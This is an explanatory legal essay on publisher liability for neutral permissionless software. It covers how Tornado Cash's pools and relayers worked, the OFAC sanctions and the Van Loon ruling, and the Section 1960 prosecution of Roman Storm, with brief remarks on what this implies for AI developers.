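# Developer liability for neutral permissionless software after the mixer sanctions cases, and what it implies for AI developers

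## What is permissionless software, and how did Tornado Cash work?

Permissionless software is software that anyone can use without approval from its author or an operator, meaning someone who runs a service for others and can stop or change it. Examples include a file-encryption program and an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It is hardest to decide when the publisher of such a tool is liable for what strangers do with it if the software is neutral. Neutral software treats all users alike and has substantial lawful uses, though some people use it for crime.

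American and Dutch authorities have pressed that question over Tornado Cash, a mixer, which is a program that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that deposits and withdrawals are hard to link. It launched in August 2019, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Crypto privacy after sanctions*. Judge Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, describes a man who used it to donate to the Ukrainian war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him. North Korea's Lazarus Group used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, and prosecutors in New York charged two of its three founders. Much of the argument over both the sanctions and the charges was about who controlled which part of the system.

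### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many independent computers maintain together. Tornado Cash began on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether (ETH). A person can open an Ethereum account without giving a name, by installing a program called a wallet, which generates an address (a public account number) and a private key (which works like a password). But the record permanently shows the sender's address, the recipient's address and the amount of every transfer. Once someone connects an address to a person, perhaps because that person used it to pay for airport Wi-Fi, they can see its entire transaction history.

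A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs automatically when someone sends it a valid instruction. It has its own address and can hold money that no person has a key to, so that the code alone determines where the money goes. Its developer can include a power to change the program later. Without that power, the contract is immutable, meaning that nobody, including the developer, can change or remove it. A developer who included the power can later give it up by transferring it to the "zero address", which has no private key, so nobody can reverse the transfer.

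The operators of older mixers such as Blender.io took customers' coins, mixed them and sent back other coins, often for a fee. Customers had to trust the operators not to steal the money or keep records. The main Tornado Cash pools, by contrast, have been non-custodial since May 2020, so no author or operator can move users' money. Before then, the developers could change the way many of the pools checked withdrawals.

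### One deposit and one withdrawal

Suppose Alice has 100 ETH at an address that people know to be hers, and wants to move it to a new address with no visible connection to the old one. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group that fought the sanctions in court, published a guide to the process in 2022, and *zkMixer* (2025), a paper proposing a different mixer, gives a simplified version. In outline:

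1. Alice's computer generates a deposit note, a long string of digits in two parts, a "secret" and a "nullifier". She shows it to nobody.
2. She sends 100 ETH to the pool contract for that amount, along with a hash of the note. (A hash is a kind of fingerprint: easy to compute from the note, but practically impossible to turn back into it.) The contract adds the hash to a public list. Anyone watching can see that Alice's address made a deposit.
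3. Later, her computer produces a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without giving away anything else. The statement here is that she knows the note behind one of the hashes on the list. She submits the proof with a hash of the nullifier and the new address.
4. The contract checks the proof, and checks that the nullifier's hash has not turned up before. If both checks succeed, it sends 100 ETH to the new address and records the nullifier's hash, so that Alice cannot withdraw twice.

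Let *k* be the nullifier, *r* the secret and *H* the hash function. At deposit, the contract records *C* = *H*(*k*, *r*). To withdraw, Alice publishes *h* = *H*(*k*) and proves that she knows some *k* and *r* for which *H*(*k*, *r*) is on the list and *H*(*k*) = *h*. An observer sees every *C* and every *h* but cannot match them without knowing the notes.

Fixed deposit amounts matter as much to privacy as the cryptography. If a pool accepted any sum, an observer could easily link a deposit of 73.2 ETH to a later withdrawal of 73.2 ETH. Tornado Cash therefore had separate pools for 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ETH, and others for various tokens, as *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (2025) explains.

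Alice still needs a way to pay for the withdrawal. Ethereum charges a fee, known as gas, for every transaction, and her new address is empty. If she tops it up from her old address, she creates the link she wanted to avoid. She can instead use a relayer, a third party who receives the proof from her privately, submits it to the contract, pays the gas and keeps part of the withdrawal as a fee. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) gives 0.02 ETH as an example of the fee on a 1 ETH withdrawal. The relayer cannot see which deposit the money came from, and cannot divert it, because the contract pays out only to the address Alice chose.

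Depositors can withdraw the same amount they put in, as Willett puts it. Coin Center slightly overstates this when it says users can withdraw only "the specific tokens they originally deposited", because ether in a pool is a single balance without serial numbers. The important point for custody is that nobody can take out Alice's 100 ETH without her note.

### How much a pool hides

Suppose 100 people, including Alice, have each made one deposit in the 100 ETH pool before she withdraws, and an observer has no other clues. Each deposit is equally likely to be the source, so the observer has a 1 in 100 chance of linking her withdrawal to the right one. In general, the chance is 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of equal deposits in the pool. *Tutela* (2022), a paper presenting a tool for measuring privacy on Ethereum, calls *n* the anonymity set. Deposits whose owners have already withdrawn still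 count, since the observer cannot tell which ones those are. If Alice is the only depositor, *n* is 1 and the observer can link her withdrawal to her deposit with certainty.

"No other clues" is a strong assumption, though. Alice may withdraw five minutes after depositing, or pay the gas from an account with her name on it. If such clues rule out 90 of the 100 deposits, the observer's odds improve to 1 in 10. A survey of mixers, *SoK* (2025), reports that user behaviour, relayer patterns and gas data can shrink the set of plausible deposits far below its advertised size. The phrase "untraceable transfers" in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, is therefore too strong, at least for careless users.

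Users could also choose to give up the privacy. The developers published an optional Compliance Tool that turns a deposit note into a report showing where the withdrawn money came from, which a user can give to an exchange or a regulator.

### Who controlled which part

Tornado Cash was several things at once, and different people had power over each.

| Layer | What it did | Who could change or stop it |
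| --- | --- | --- |
| Pools | Held deposits and paid out against a valid proof | Nobody, for the main pools, after May 2020 |
| Front end (the tornado.cash website) | Gave most people a way to use the pools and find a relayer | Whoever ran the site |
| Relayer registry | Listed relayers and collected a fee from them | Token holders, by vote |
| Governance contract and TORN token | Let holders vote on the registry and some optional features | Holders who locked up their tokens |
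| Source code repository | Let anyone read and copy the program's text | The account's owners, for their own copy only |

Until May 2020, one of the project's addresses held an "operator" permission over many of the pools, which allowed it to replace the component that checks proofs. Whoever controlled that address could in principle have installed a checker that accepted a false proof and paid out money to someone who had deposited none. On that view, the pools became fully non-custodial only in May 2020, when the developers installed a final version of the checker, to which more than 1,100 volunteers had contributed, and gave up the permission by transferring it to the zero address.

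Coin Center's catalogue of the August 2022 sanctions list has 38 addresses. Twenty are immutable pools, six are contracts that token holders partly controlled, and two are for donations. The other ten are outdated contracts that still had an operator. They had fallen out of use by 2022, and five had never had a user.

Once the pools were immutable, the developers announced a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a body whose members make decisions by voting with tokens, in this case TORN. Its members can change the relayer registry but not the pools. Willett notes that most TORN holders had never taken the steps needed to vote.

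L2BEAT's *Tornado Cash* points out that the pools themselves charge no fee. But relayers must stake some TORN to join the relayer registry, and for most withdrawals through a relayer, the registry takes a fee from the relayer and pays it to holders who have locked their TORN in the governance contract. More use of the mixer could therefore mean more income for TORN holders.

People who agree on these facts still disagree about what Tornado Cash was. Coin Center describes it as essentially the pools, with some optional extras around them. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, focuses on the services around the pools. It concedes that the website transmitted no money but calls the relayers plainly money transmitters. It adds that users found the relayers through the website and a service that the developers maintained, and that the developers profited indirectly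 because relayers had to buy TORN. Prosecutors similarly argued that the founders paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the mixer and took out more than $12 million.

Each side is right about the layer it focuses on. Relayers were optional in that the code did not require them, but a user with a new, empty address had a strong reason to use one.

The repository is the layer closest to ordinary publishing. Its owners can delete their own copy, but not the copies other people have downloaded or the contracts already running on Ethereum. Even while the sanctions were in force, the Treasury told Americans they could interact with the open-source code, but not with its transaction and pooling functions.

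### The kinds of liability

A developer in this position has four main legal risks under American law.

- Sanctions: under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can block foreign persons and their property, and it is a crime to violate the resulting ban or conspire to do so.
- Licensing crimes: Section 1960 of the federal criminal code punishes running a money transmitting business without registering it, and also transmitting money that one knows to come from crime, with up to five years in prison.
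- Conspiracy: prosecutors can charge an agreement with others to commit a crime, such as money laundering, even if the developer never handled the money.
- Civil suits: victims, users or regulators can ask a court for damages or an order against the developer, often on a theory of secondary liability, meaning legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed.

Sanctions work differently from criminal charges. Levin, McDonald and colleagues, in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, describe a listing as an immediate, blanket ban on dealings. It requires no trial and applies to users as well as developers, including users with no connection to any crime. A conspiracy charge targets one person, and prosecutors must prove what that person agreed to.

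### Timeline

- 8 August 2022: OFAC put the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address on its sanctions list. That same month Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the three founders.
- 8 November 2022: OFAC withdrew the listing and issued a new one, with 53 more addresses by Coin Center's count.
- 23 August 2023: US prosecutors announced an indictment of the other two founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, for conspiracy to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business.
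- May 2024: a Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months. He appealed, and in February 2025 he obtained supervised release while he waited, according to the law firm Foley.
- 26 September 2024: Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case against Storm, in a ruling from the bench that Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement* (2024) reports.
- 26 November 2024: a federal appeals court held in *Van Loon* that the immutable contracts were not "property" that OFAC could block.
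- 21 March 2025: OFAC took Tornado Cash off the list, as the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court confirms.
- 15 May 2025: prosecutors dropped the part of the licensing charge that concerned failure to register, after a Justice Department memo of 7 April narrowed its policy on cryptocurrency cases.
- 6 August 2025: a jury convicted Storm on the remaining licensing charge and deadlocked on money laundering and sanctions.
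- 30 September 2025: Storm asked the judge to acquit him despite the verdict.
- 9 March 2026: prosecutors told the court that they intended to retry the two deadlocked charges, and asked for a date in October 2026.

The last two entries come from *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), an update dated 24 March 2026 from the DeFi Education Fund, an industry group. At that point, Failla had not sentenced Storm or heard argument on the acquittal motion, which was scheduled for 9 April. Later rulings could affect the verdict, so anyone relying on it will need to check the docket.

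## Can a government sanction software that nobody controls?

When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, it relied on a law about property, but the main pools arguably had no owner. A federal appeals court later held that the Treasury therefore could not sanction them. The ruling is fairly narrow because it covers only contracts that nobody can change and does not protect the people who wrote them.

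### How sanctions under IEEPA work

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977. It gives the President extra economic powers if he or she declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The most important is the power to block "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof ...". Blocking freezes the property and bans dealings in it.

The President issues an executive order describing the conduct to be punished, and the Treasury decides who fits the description. The Treasury used two orders against Tornado Cash, one from 2015 on serious cyberattacks from abroad and one from 2016 on the North Korean government. Both also cover anyone who has "materially assisted" the main targets or given them technological support. Once OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, lists a person or entity, Americans must freeze any of its property that they hold, report it, and stop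 dealing in it unless OFAC grants a licence.

So the Treasury needs a foreign person or entity, some property, and an interest that connects them. For most targets, such as a bank or an arms dealer, nobody disputes that there is property to block.

### The 2022 listing

In *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), the U.S. Department of the Treasury said that people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group. The $7 billion seems to be all the money that had passed through the mixer, including lawful money. For comparison, according to a figure Willett later cited, nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had links to laundering.

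The Treasury also counted Tornado Cash's neutrality against it, complaining that the mixer operated "indiscriminately", made no attempt to find out where money came from, and had repeatedly failed to impose effective controls.

The November 2022 replacement listing added the North Korea order as a second ground for the sanctions. In *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023), Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas recounts evidence that, after a theft of more than $600 million, the Lazarus Group's main address sent 2,001 ETH to a second address, which sent 2,000 ETH on to Tornado Cash in batches of 100. OFAC described Tornado Cash as an entity made up of its founders, other developers and the DAO, but did not list any of those people individually.

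Americans could no longer deposit money in the pools, and they needed a licence to withdraw even their own money. They also could not give Tornado Cash money, goods or services. Some people could break the rules without doing anything, because an Ethereum user cannot refuse an incoming transfer. Jerry Brito of Coin Center told Fortune that anyone who received a few dollars from the mixer would presumably be in "technical violation" (*US Treasury sanctions crypto mixer Tornado Cash*, 2022). The next month, OFAC said it would not prioritize enforcing its reporting rules against people who had received such small unsolicited sums.

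### Why the trial judge sided with the Treasury

Six users sued in September 2022, and Pitman ruled against them on 17 August 2023. He started from the rule that in national security matters, courts had to defer to an agency's application of its own regulations unless that application was plainly inconsistent with them.

OFAC's regulations count an association as an entity, and in ordinary English an association is a group of people who have joined together for a common purpose. Pitman found that the founders, developers and DAO met this definition because they had advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay contributors and set up a way of paying relayers. The users objected that many people held TORN without agreeing to anything. Pitman compared these holders to shareholders who never vote, since a company is still an entity when shareholders are passive.

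OFAC's definition of property also includes "contracts of any nature whatsoever". Pitman classed smart contracts as unilateral contracts, meaning offers that someone accepts by acting rather than by promising. The users had themselves compared a smart contract to a vending machine, and he pointed out that a vending machine involves the same kind of offer. He did not think it mattered that a smart contract runs without human help or that nobody can alter it.

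Pitman relied on the relayer fees to find that the DAO had an interest in the property. About 84% of Tornado Cash transactions used a relayer, and he found that the fees gave the DAO a regular income in TORN. He cited an earlier appeals court ruling that Hamas had an interest in a charity's property because the charity raised money for Hamas.

This is a fair description of Tornado Cash as a business, but a less convincing account of who owned the pools. The users argued that a power company profits from hot weather without having a property interest in the weather. Pitman answered that the company does own its equipment. But the parties were arguing about whether the pools were more like the weather or the equipment.

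### Why the appeals court disagreed

The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed Pitman on 26 November 2024. Willett, writing for all three judges, decided the case solely on the meaning of "property". IEEPA does not define the word, so he looked for its ordinary meaning in 1977. The dictionaries, Supreme Court cases and older legal writers he cites agree that property is something a person can own. On his reading, ownership requires some control, though not total control, and one of its most essential parts is the right to exclude others.

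The immutable pools failed that test because nobody could keep anyone out of them. Willett added that the sanctions had not stopped North Korean hackers from reaching their money, since the pools still worked for anyone with an internet connection.

A right to exclude people is different from the ability to do it. The owner of a satellite that has stopped responding, for example, still owns it. But the developers gave up control deliberately and permanently, which looks more like abandoning a thing than losing touch with it.

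As a fallback, the Treasury relied on OFAC's definition of property. Willett replied that everything specific on OFAC's list, from mortgages to patents, can be owned, so the list's general phrases should also cover only things that can be owned. He then considered the two main categories the Treasury had cited.

A contract needs at least two parties, and an immutable pool has nobody on the other side to make or accept an offer. Nobody can shut down the pools, whereas the owner of a vending machine can restock it, change the price or unplug it. Willett reasoned that even if the developers had once made an open offer to the public, they withdrew it when they gave up control. He accepted that the operator of a changeable mixer could use it to make and carry out a contract with a customer.

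The pools were not services either. Willett took a service to mean human effort on someone's behalf, and the pools involve none. He called them tools that people use in providing a service. Even if mixing is a service, having a right to it does not mean owning whatever performs it, just as a homeowner with a right to rubbish collection does not own the collector.

Willett also rejected the Treasury's argument about profit. The Treasury had not shown that any foreign national had locked up tokens and received fees, and in any case the fees came from the relayer registry, not the pools. Willett was correct about the code, but he gave little weight to how much the relayers depended on the pools, without which they would have had nothing to do.

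### How much depended on Loper Bright

Between the two rulings, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). It overruled the 40-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. That undercut Pitman's decision to start from OFAC's regulations, so Willett began with the statute.

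The change probably affected Willett's method more than the result, because he concluded that the Treasury would lose even under OFAC's own definition. *Loper Bright* still leaves room for agencies to define terms when Congress has expressly told them to, and IEEPA authorizes the President to issue "regulations prescribing definitions". Willett did not settle how much weight that gives OFAC's definition, so a court elsewhere could give it more weight and then accept Pitman's broad reading of "contracts".

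### What the ruling left alone

The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether Tornado Cash is an entity or whether it has an interest in the pools, so it neither approved nor rejected Pitman's reasoning about associations. A loose group of developers and token holders could still count as an entity that OFAC can list.

The ruling also didn't cover contracts that can be changed. Many DAOs keep some control over their networks, and BCLP, in *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, doubts that the court's reasoning would help them. This gives developers an odd incentive to give up the power to fix bugs or shut out thieves, because doing so may put their software beyond the reach of sanctions. Some developers may not have that choice. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points to legislation requiring that DAOs' smart contracts be capable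 of amendment.

Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of technology that sanctions cannot reach, but said updating the law was up to Congress. He also distinguished the software from the people who abuse it. The Lazarus Group stayed on the sanctions list, so dealing in its money remained illegal no matter which program had moved it.

The ruling also did not shield the founders. OFAC had listed Roman Semenov by name in August 2023, on the day prosecutors announced the charges against him and Storm, and Storm still faced a charge of conspiring to violate sanctions. A person is much easier to sanction under IEEPA than an immutable contract, because a person can clearly own property.

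A Fifth Circuit decision binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Courts elsewhere can choose whether to follow it, including on harder questions such as whether downloadable AI model weights are property that OFAC could block.

### The Coin Center case

For a while, a second appeals court seemed likely to rule. Coin Center's *Complaint* (2022), filed in Florida that October with three individual plaintiffs, also challenged the listing. On 30 October 2023, Judge T. Kent Wetherell ruled for the Treasury. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal* reprints much of his opinion.

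The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that the listing violated their freedom of association by taking away a private way to donate. Wetherell answered that they could still donate and organizations could still accept anonymous gifts. He noted that one plaintiff had described Tornado Cash as part of "his regular rotation of privacy tools", which implied that there were others. In Texas, Pitman had likewise found no constitutional right to donate through a particular service.

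Coin Center appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. After *Van Loon*, *Fifth Circuit Overturns OFAC Sanctions Against Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (Fintech and Digital Assets, 2024) raised the possibility of a circuit split, in which two appeals courts read the same law differently, which can prompt the Supreme Court to step in. No split arose. After the Treasury dropped the sanctions, the two sides jointly asked the court to end the case, as The Block reported in *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to an end* (2025). On 3 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit vacated Wetherell's ruling and ordered the case dismissed, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*. The Treasury therefore lost a favourable precedent, and *Van Loon* was left as the only appellate decision on the listing.

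### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA has another limit that could matter for software. The President may not use it to restrict, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format or medium. Congress gave publications, films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs as examples. The limit does not protect material that certain export controls or the espionage laws cover.

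Courts have sometimes read the exemption broadly. In *Cernuda v. Heavey* (1989), a federal judge in Florida applied an earlier version from a related statute to Cuban paintings the government had seized. In 2020, two federal courts blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because banning the app would indirectly restrict the videos people shared on it.

The argument for code is that source code is text that programmers read and learn from, and that a CD-ROM can hold a program as easily as an encyclopaedia. Coin Center (2024) cited *Cernuda* in a brief in Storm's criminal case, but the judge let the sanctions charge go to trial.

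However, a running mixer moves money, which is hard to describe as importing or exporting information. OFAC's regulations also deny the exemption to material that is not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and to substantive changes to existing material. Under that rule, someone who posts finished code for anyone to use has a strong claim to the exemption, much stronger than that of someone who customizes a program for a sanctioned buyer or maintains a service the buyer uses. OFAC's rule may be narrower than Congress intended, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would have to decide that independently.

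The exemption did not decide either lawsuit over the listing, partly because the Treasury had avoided conflicting with it directly by leaving Americans free to copy, publish and teach the code. Pitman rejected the users' free-speech claim based on the distinction between studying the code and running it.

### The Treasury's retreat

When *Van Loon* returned to Pitman's court, the Treasury asked him to limit the judgment to the immutable contracts, according to the DeFi Education Fund, and warned that cancelling the whole listing would harm national security. Then, on 21 March 2025, it took Tornado Cash off the list entirely. In explaining the decision, the Treasury referred to "novel legal and policy issues" in sanctioning activity within evolving technology, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025), but it did not admit that the listing had been unlawful. Treasury Secretary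 Scott Bessent said the administration "remains deeply concerned" about North Korean hacking and money laundering, according to Axios's *Treasury delists crypto privacy tool from sanctions list* (2025).

Semenov stayed on the list. OFAC dropped the cyberattack ground for sanctioning him but kept the North Korea one (OFAC, 2025). The Treasury had lifted sanctions on the software and all its listed addresses while continuing to sanction one of its developers.

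On the day of the delisting, the U.S. Treasury also told Pitman that the lawsuit was moot, meaning there was no longer a dispute for him to decide. He disagreed. The Treasury had presented the delisting as its own choice and had not ruled out reimposing the same sanctions, according to the extracts from his order in Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory*. At the end of April 2025 he declared the designation unlawful, set it aside and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it. The quoted wording covers the whole designation, without the limit the Treasury had requested. It does not clearly prevent a new listing on a different basis, such as one confined to changeable contracts.

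The Treasury's tone has changed since 2022, when it called privacy the "purported purpose" of mixers. In a 2026 report to Congress, it acknowledged that mixers have lawful uses.

The Treasury has also given up a different approach to mixers. In October 2023 its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which enforces money-laundering rules, proposed treating mixing that involved a foreign country as a "primary money laundering concern". Banks, exchanges and other financial institutions would have had to keep records of transactions they suspected of involving a mixer and report them to FinCEN, but mixers would not have been banned. Blockworks described the proposal at the time as part of a wider Treasury offensive against mixers.

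That approach avoided the problem in *Van Loon* because the duties would have fallen on companies that regulators can identify and fine, whether or not anyone owned the pools. It could also have burdened lawful users, because financial institutions would have had to report those users' transactions merely because a mixer was involved.

On 5 October 2026, FinCEN (2026) announced that it was withdrawing the proposal. It cited the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda and said it had considered the public comments. Pape (2026) reports in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* that FinCEN also withdrew a 2020 proposal for new record-keeping and reporting on some transactions with wallets that people control themselves. Neither proposal had taken effect, so the existing duties of banks and exchanges, such as reporting suspicious transactions, did not change.

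## When is the author of a mixer running an unlicensed money business?

FinCEN decides which businesses must register as money transmitters, and Section 1960 makes it a crime to run one unlawfully. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to do so, even though Tornado Cash's founders had been unable to move users' money out of its main pools since May 2020. Prosecutors had also dropped the claim that he should have registered. His conviction depends largely on whether a person can transmit money without controlling it.

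### What Section 1960 requires

Section 1960, in the text that OpenJurist's *18 USC 1960* reproduces, applies to anyone who knowingly runs, controls or owns any part of an unlicensed money transmitting business. A prosecutor must prove four things:

1. The business transmits money, which includes "transferring funds on behalf of the public by any and all means".
2. It affects interstate or foreign commerce, as almost any online business does.
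3. The defendant knowingly ran or owned at least part of it.
4. It is "unlicensed" in one of three senses, which lawyers call by the letters of their paragraphs.

| Route | Why the business counts as unlicensed | What the defendant must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (A) State licence | It has no licence in a state where operating without one is a crime | Nothing about the licensing rule |
| (B) Federal registration | It has not followed the federal rules on registering with FinCEN | The text does not mention knowledge of the duty to register |
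| (C) Criminal funds | It moves money that comes from crime or that is meant to support crime | That the money came from crime (the wording is less clear about money meant for future crime) |

Congress added route (C) in the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act. Prosecutors have used the statute against mixers since at least 2019, when they charged Larry Harmon over a bitcoin mixer called Helix in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*United States v. Harmon*). Storm was charged with conspiracy, so the jury had to decide whether he had agreed with others to run an unlicensed money business.

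The first element is hard to settle because American law has several definitions of money transmission. Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* counts roughly four, found in Section 1960, the Bank Secrecy Act (the main US statute against money laundering), FinCEN's regulations, and FinCEN's guidance on those regulations. The regulations describe two steps, accepting money from one person and transmitting it to another person or place, while Section 1960 mentions only "transferring". It is easier to argue that a mixer's developer transferred money than that the developer accepted it.

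On 7 April 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from the New York federal courts, considered how these definitions relate in *United States v. Goklu* (Park, 2026). Mustafa Goklu had met an undercover agent in his car and exchanged the agent's bitcoin for cash, keeping an 8% commission. The court held that any business meeting FinCEN's definition is also "transferring funds" under Section 1960, but added that courts do not simply import FinCEN's definition into the criminal statute. Meeting FinCEN's two steps is therefore enough to be covered by Section 1960, but may not be necessary.

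Goklu also argued that transmitting requires a third party to receive the money. Park disagreed, because the agent's money had moved from a digital wallet to his hand, which was "another location". That probably rules out the defence that a mixer user like Alice is only sending money to herself. But Goklu took the bitcoin into his own wallet before paying out, so the court had no reason to decide whether someone who never holds the money can transmit it.

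### FinCEN's line between services and software

In May 2019, three months before Tornado Cash launched, FinCEN published guidance on cryptocurrency businesses. Under the guidance, anyone who provides an anonymizing service, by accepting customers' cryptocurrency and sending it on in a way designed to hide its source, is a money transmitter. Supplying anonymizing software, which people use to hide their own transactions, does not make someone a money transmitter.

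FinCEN based the second half on an exemption in its regulations for people who provide only the "delivery, communication, or network access services" that a money transmitter uses. Coin Center welcomed the distinction at the time and said it had long argued for the same reading.

The guidance also covers wallets. FinCEN asks who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the intermediary has "total independent control" over it. A company that holds customers' keys usually has that control, but a publisher of software that lets users keep their own keys does not.

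The immutable pools look much more like software than a service under these tests. But another passage is less helpful to developers. In it, FinCEN compares a decentralized application to a bitcoin cash machine, whose owner is a money transmitter even though the machine carries out the transactions. FinCEN says that if an application accepts and transmits value, the application, its owners or operators, or both may be money transmitters, whether or not they make a profit.

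So the guidance gave the Tornado Cash developers a good argument but no guarantee that it would succeed. They could argue that nobody owned or operated the pools, but a prosecutor could respond that people did operate the website and the relayer system, and that these together made a service. The guidance also doesn't bind a judge interpreting a criminal statute, because it is only FinCEN's explanation of its own rules.

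### Must a money transmitter control the money?

In 2024, Storm asked Judge Failla to dismiss the case. He argued that users had "total independent control" of their funds and that Tornado Cash charged no fee for transmitting them, according to DLA Piper (2024). The Blockchain Association (2024), an industry group, argued in a brief that both Section 1960 and FinCEN's regulations require control of the funds.

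The defence reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words. Blockworks' *Tornado Cash developer conviction raises alarm for open-source devs* quotes Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center as saying that he cannot transfer someone's funds unless he has possession and control of them. The statute's examples, such as wires and couriers, mostly involve a business that takes charge of the customer's money. A control requirement also sets a clear limit. Without one, it is hard to explain why the maker of a wallet program and the computers that maintain Ethereum are not transmitting money too.

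Prosecutors started from the statute's text, in which Congress wrote "by any and all means" and did not mention control. In 2024 they pointed out that a USB cable transfers data and a frying pan transfers heat, although neither controls what it transfers. That is a fair point about the verb "transfer", but it doesn't help much in deciding who is responsible, because people don't usually say that a pan's manufacturer transfers heat. The prosecution still needed to connect the founders to the transfers.

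Prosecutors relied mainly on the relayers to argue that Tornado Cash transferred users' funds. In their November 2025 opposition to Storm's acquittal motion, they conceded little about deposits but put more weight on withdrawals, which they called transfers "performed exclusively by Tornado Cash, not the user's wallet", according to L33tz's *Roman Storm Should Not Be Acquitted, Government Says* in The Rage, a publication critical of the prosecution. At the April 2026 hearing, the prosecutor Ben Arad explained that a relayer, not the user, submits the withdrawal to the blockchain. For deposits, he argued that the website gave instructions to the user's wallet, and he compared this to a man who emails someone instructions to wire money to an account and takes a fee, according to L33tz's *Acquittal For Storm?*.

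The withdrawal argument is stronger than the deposit argument because a relayer carries out a step that the customer wants and pays for. But "exclusively" overstates the relayer's role. According to Judge Pitman's figure in the sanctions case, about one in six transactions used no relayer, and a user who had some ether at the new address could submit the withdrawal directly. A relayer also cannot redirect the money, so a court would still have to accept that someone can transmit money without controlling it.

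The relayers were also separate people and companies. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports from court documents that one of them in 2022 was Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics firm that later helped the government build its case. Storm called this a double standard. Chainalysis's involvement shows how many people a theory covering the whole relayer network could reach, but it does not show that Storm was innocent, since route (C) depends on what each person knew.

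Prosecutors described the founders and the relayers as one business. *DOJ Doubles Down On Tornado Cash UI Charges*, by L33tz, reports that they called the relayer registry and related contracts its "profit engine". When Storm said that criminals could have reached the pools without his website, prosecutors compared him to a getaway driver who points out that the robbers could have taken the bus. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that optional help can never be criminal. But driving a getaway car is not itself robbing a bank, so the comparison does not explain why providing a website counts as transferring money.

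### Judge Failla's answer

Judge Failla refused to dismiss the charges in an oral opinion on 26 September 2024. She said that "a control requirement is not in the statute" and that she would not read one into it. At that stage a judge assumes that the indictment's factual claims are true, so she was deciding only whether they described a crime.

She also rejected the idea that Tornado Cash was a charitable project. No BS Bitcoin's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm to Face Criminal Trial, Judge Rules* reports that she cited its venture capital funding, its relayers and the TORN token. Those facts help show that there was a business, but not that it transmitted anything.

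Coin Center objected that she had read the wrong text. In its view, the Bank Secrecy Act only authorizes the Treasury to impose duties, which FinCEN does through its regulations. A judge deciding whether someone failed to register would then have to interpret the regulations and, under the rule of lenity, resolve any real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. But Park later wrote in *Goklu* that the Act does require money transmitting businesses to register, and that prosecutors can rely on either the Act or the regulations.

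The objection concerned route (B). Coin Center conceded that the objection might not defeat a charge under route (C), which uses the criminal code's own definition, but expected that charge to be harder to prove because the government would have to show what Storm knew. By the time of the trial, route (C) was the only route left.

### A licensing charge without a licence

*DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness* (Raymond and Akbari, 2025) explains that prosecutors dropped route (B) in May 2025 but kept route (C). The remaining charge still had "unlicensed" in its name, but prosecutors no longer accused Storm of lacking any particular licence.

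The defence asked whom Storm should have registered with. According to L33tz in *Failla*, a prosecutor replied on a conference call that "there's no available license to move criminal proceeds" and that jurors would hear nothing about licensing. Storm later argued that route (C) applies only to businesses that have registered federally. Prosecutors called that absurd, because a business could then escape liability for moving criminal money by also failing to register.

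The prosecution has the stronger argument here. "Unlicensed money transmitting business" is a defined term, and a business can meet the definition through any one of the three routes. The word "otherwise" at the start of route (C) also suggests a separate ground. But all three routes require a money transmitting business, so the prosecution still needs to win the argument about control.

New York prosecutors were also pursuing the founders of Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin wallet with a built-in mixer. Lawyers in that case had found that senior FinCEN employees told the prosecutors that Samourai's lack of custody would "strongly suggest" it was not a money services business, FinCEN's term for the wider category that includes money transmitters. L33tz reports that a supervisor who oversaw both cases had known of this view since August 2023.

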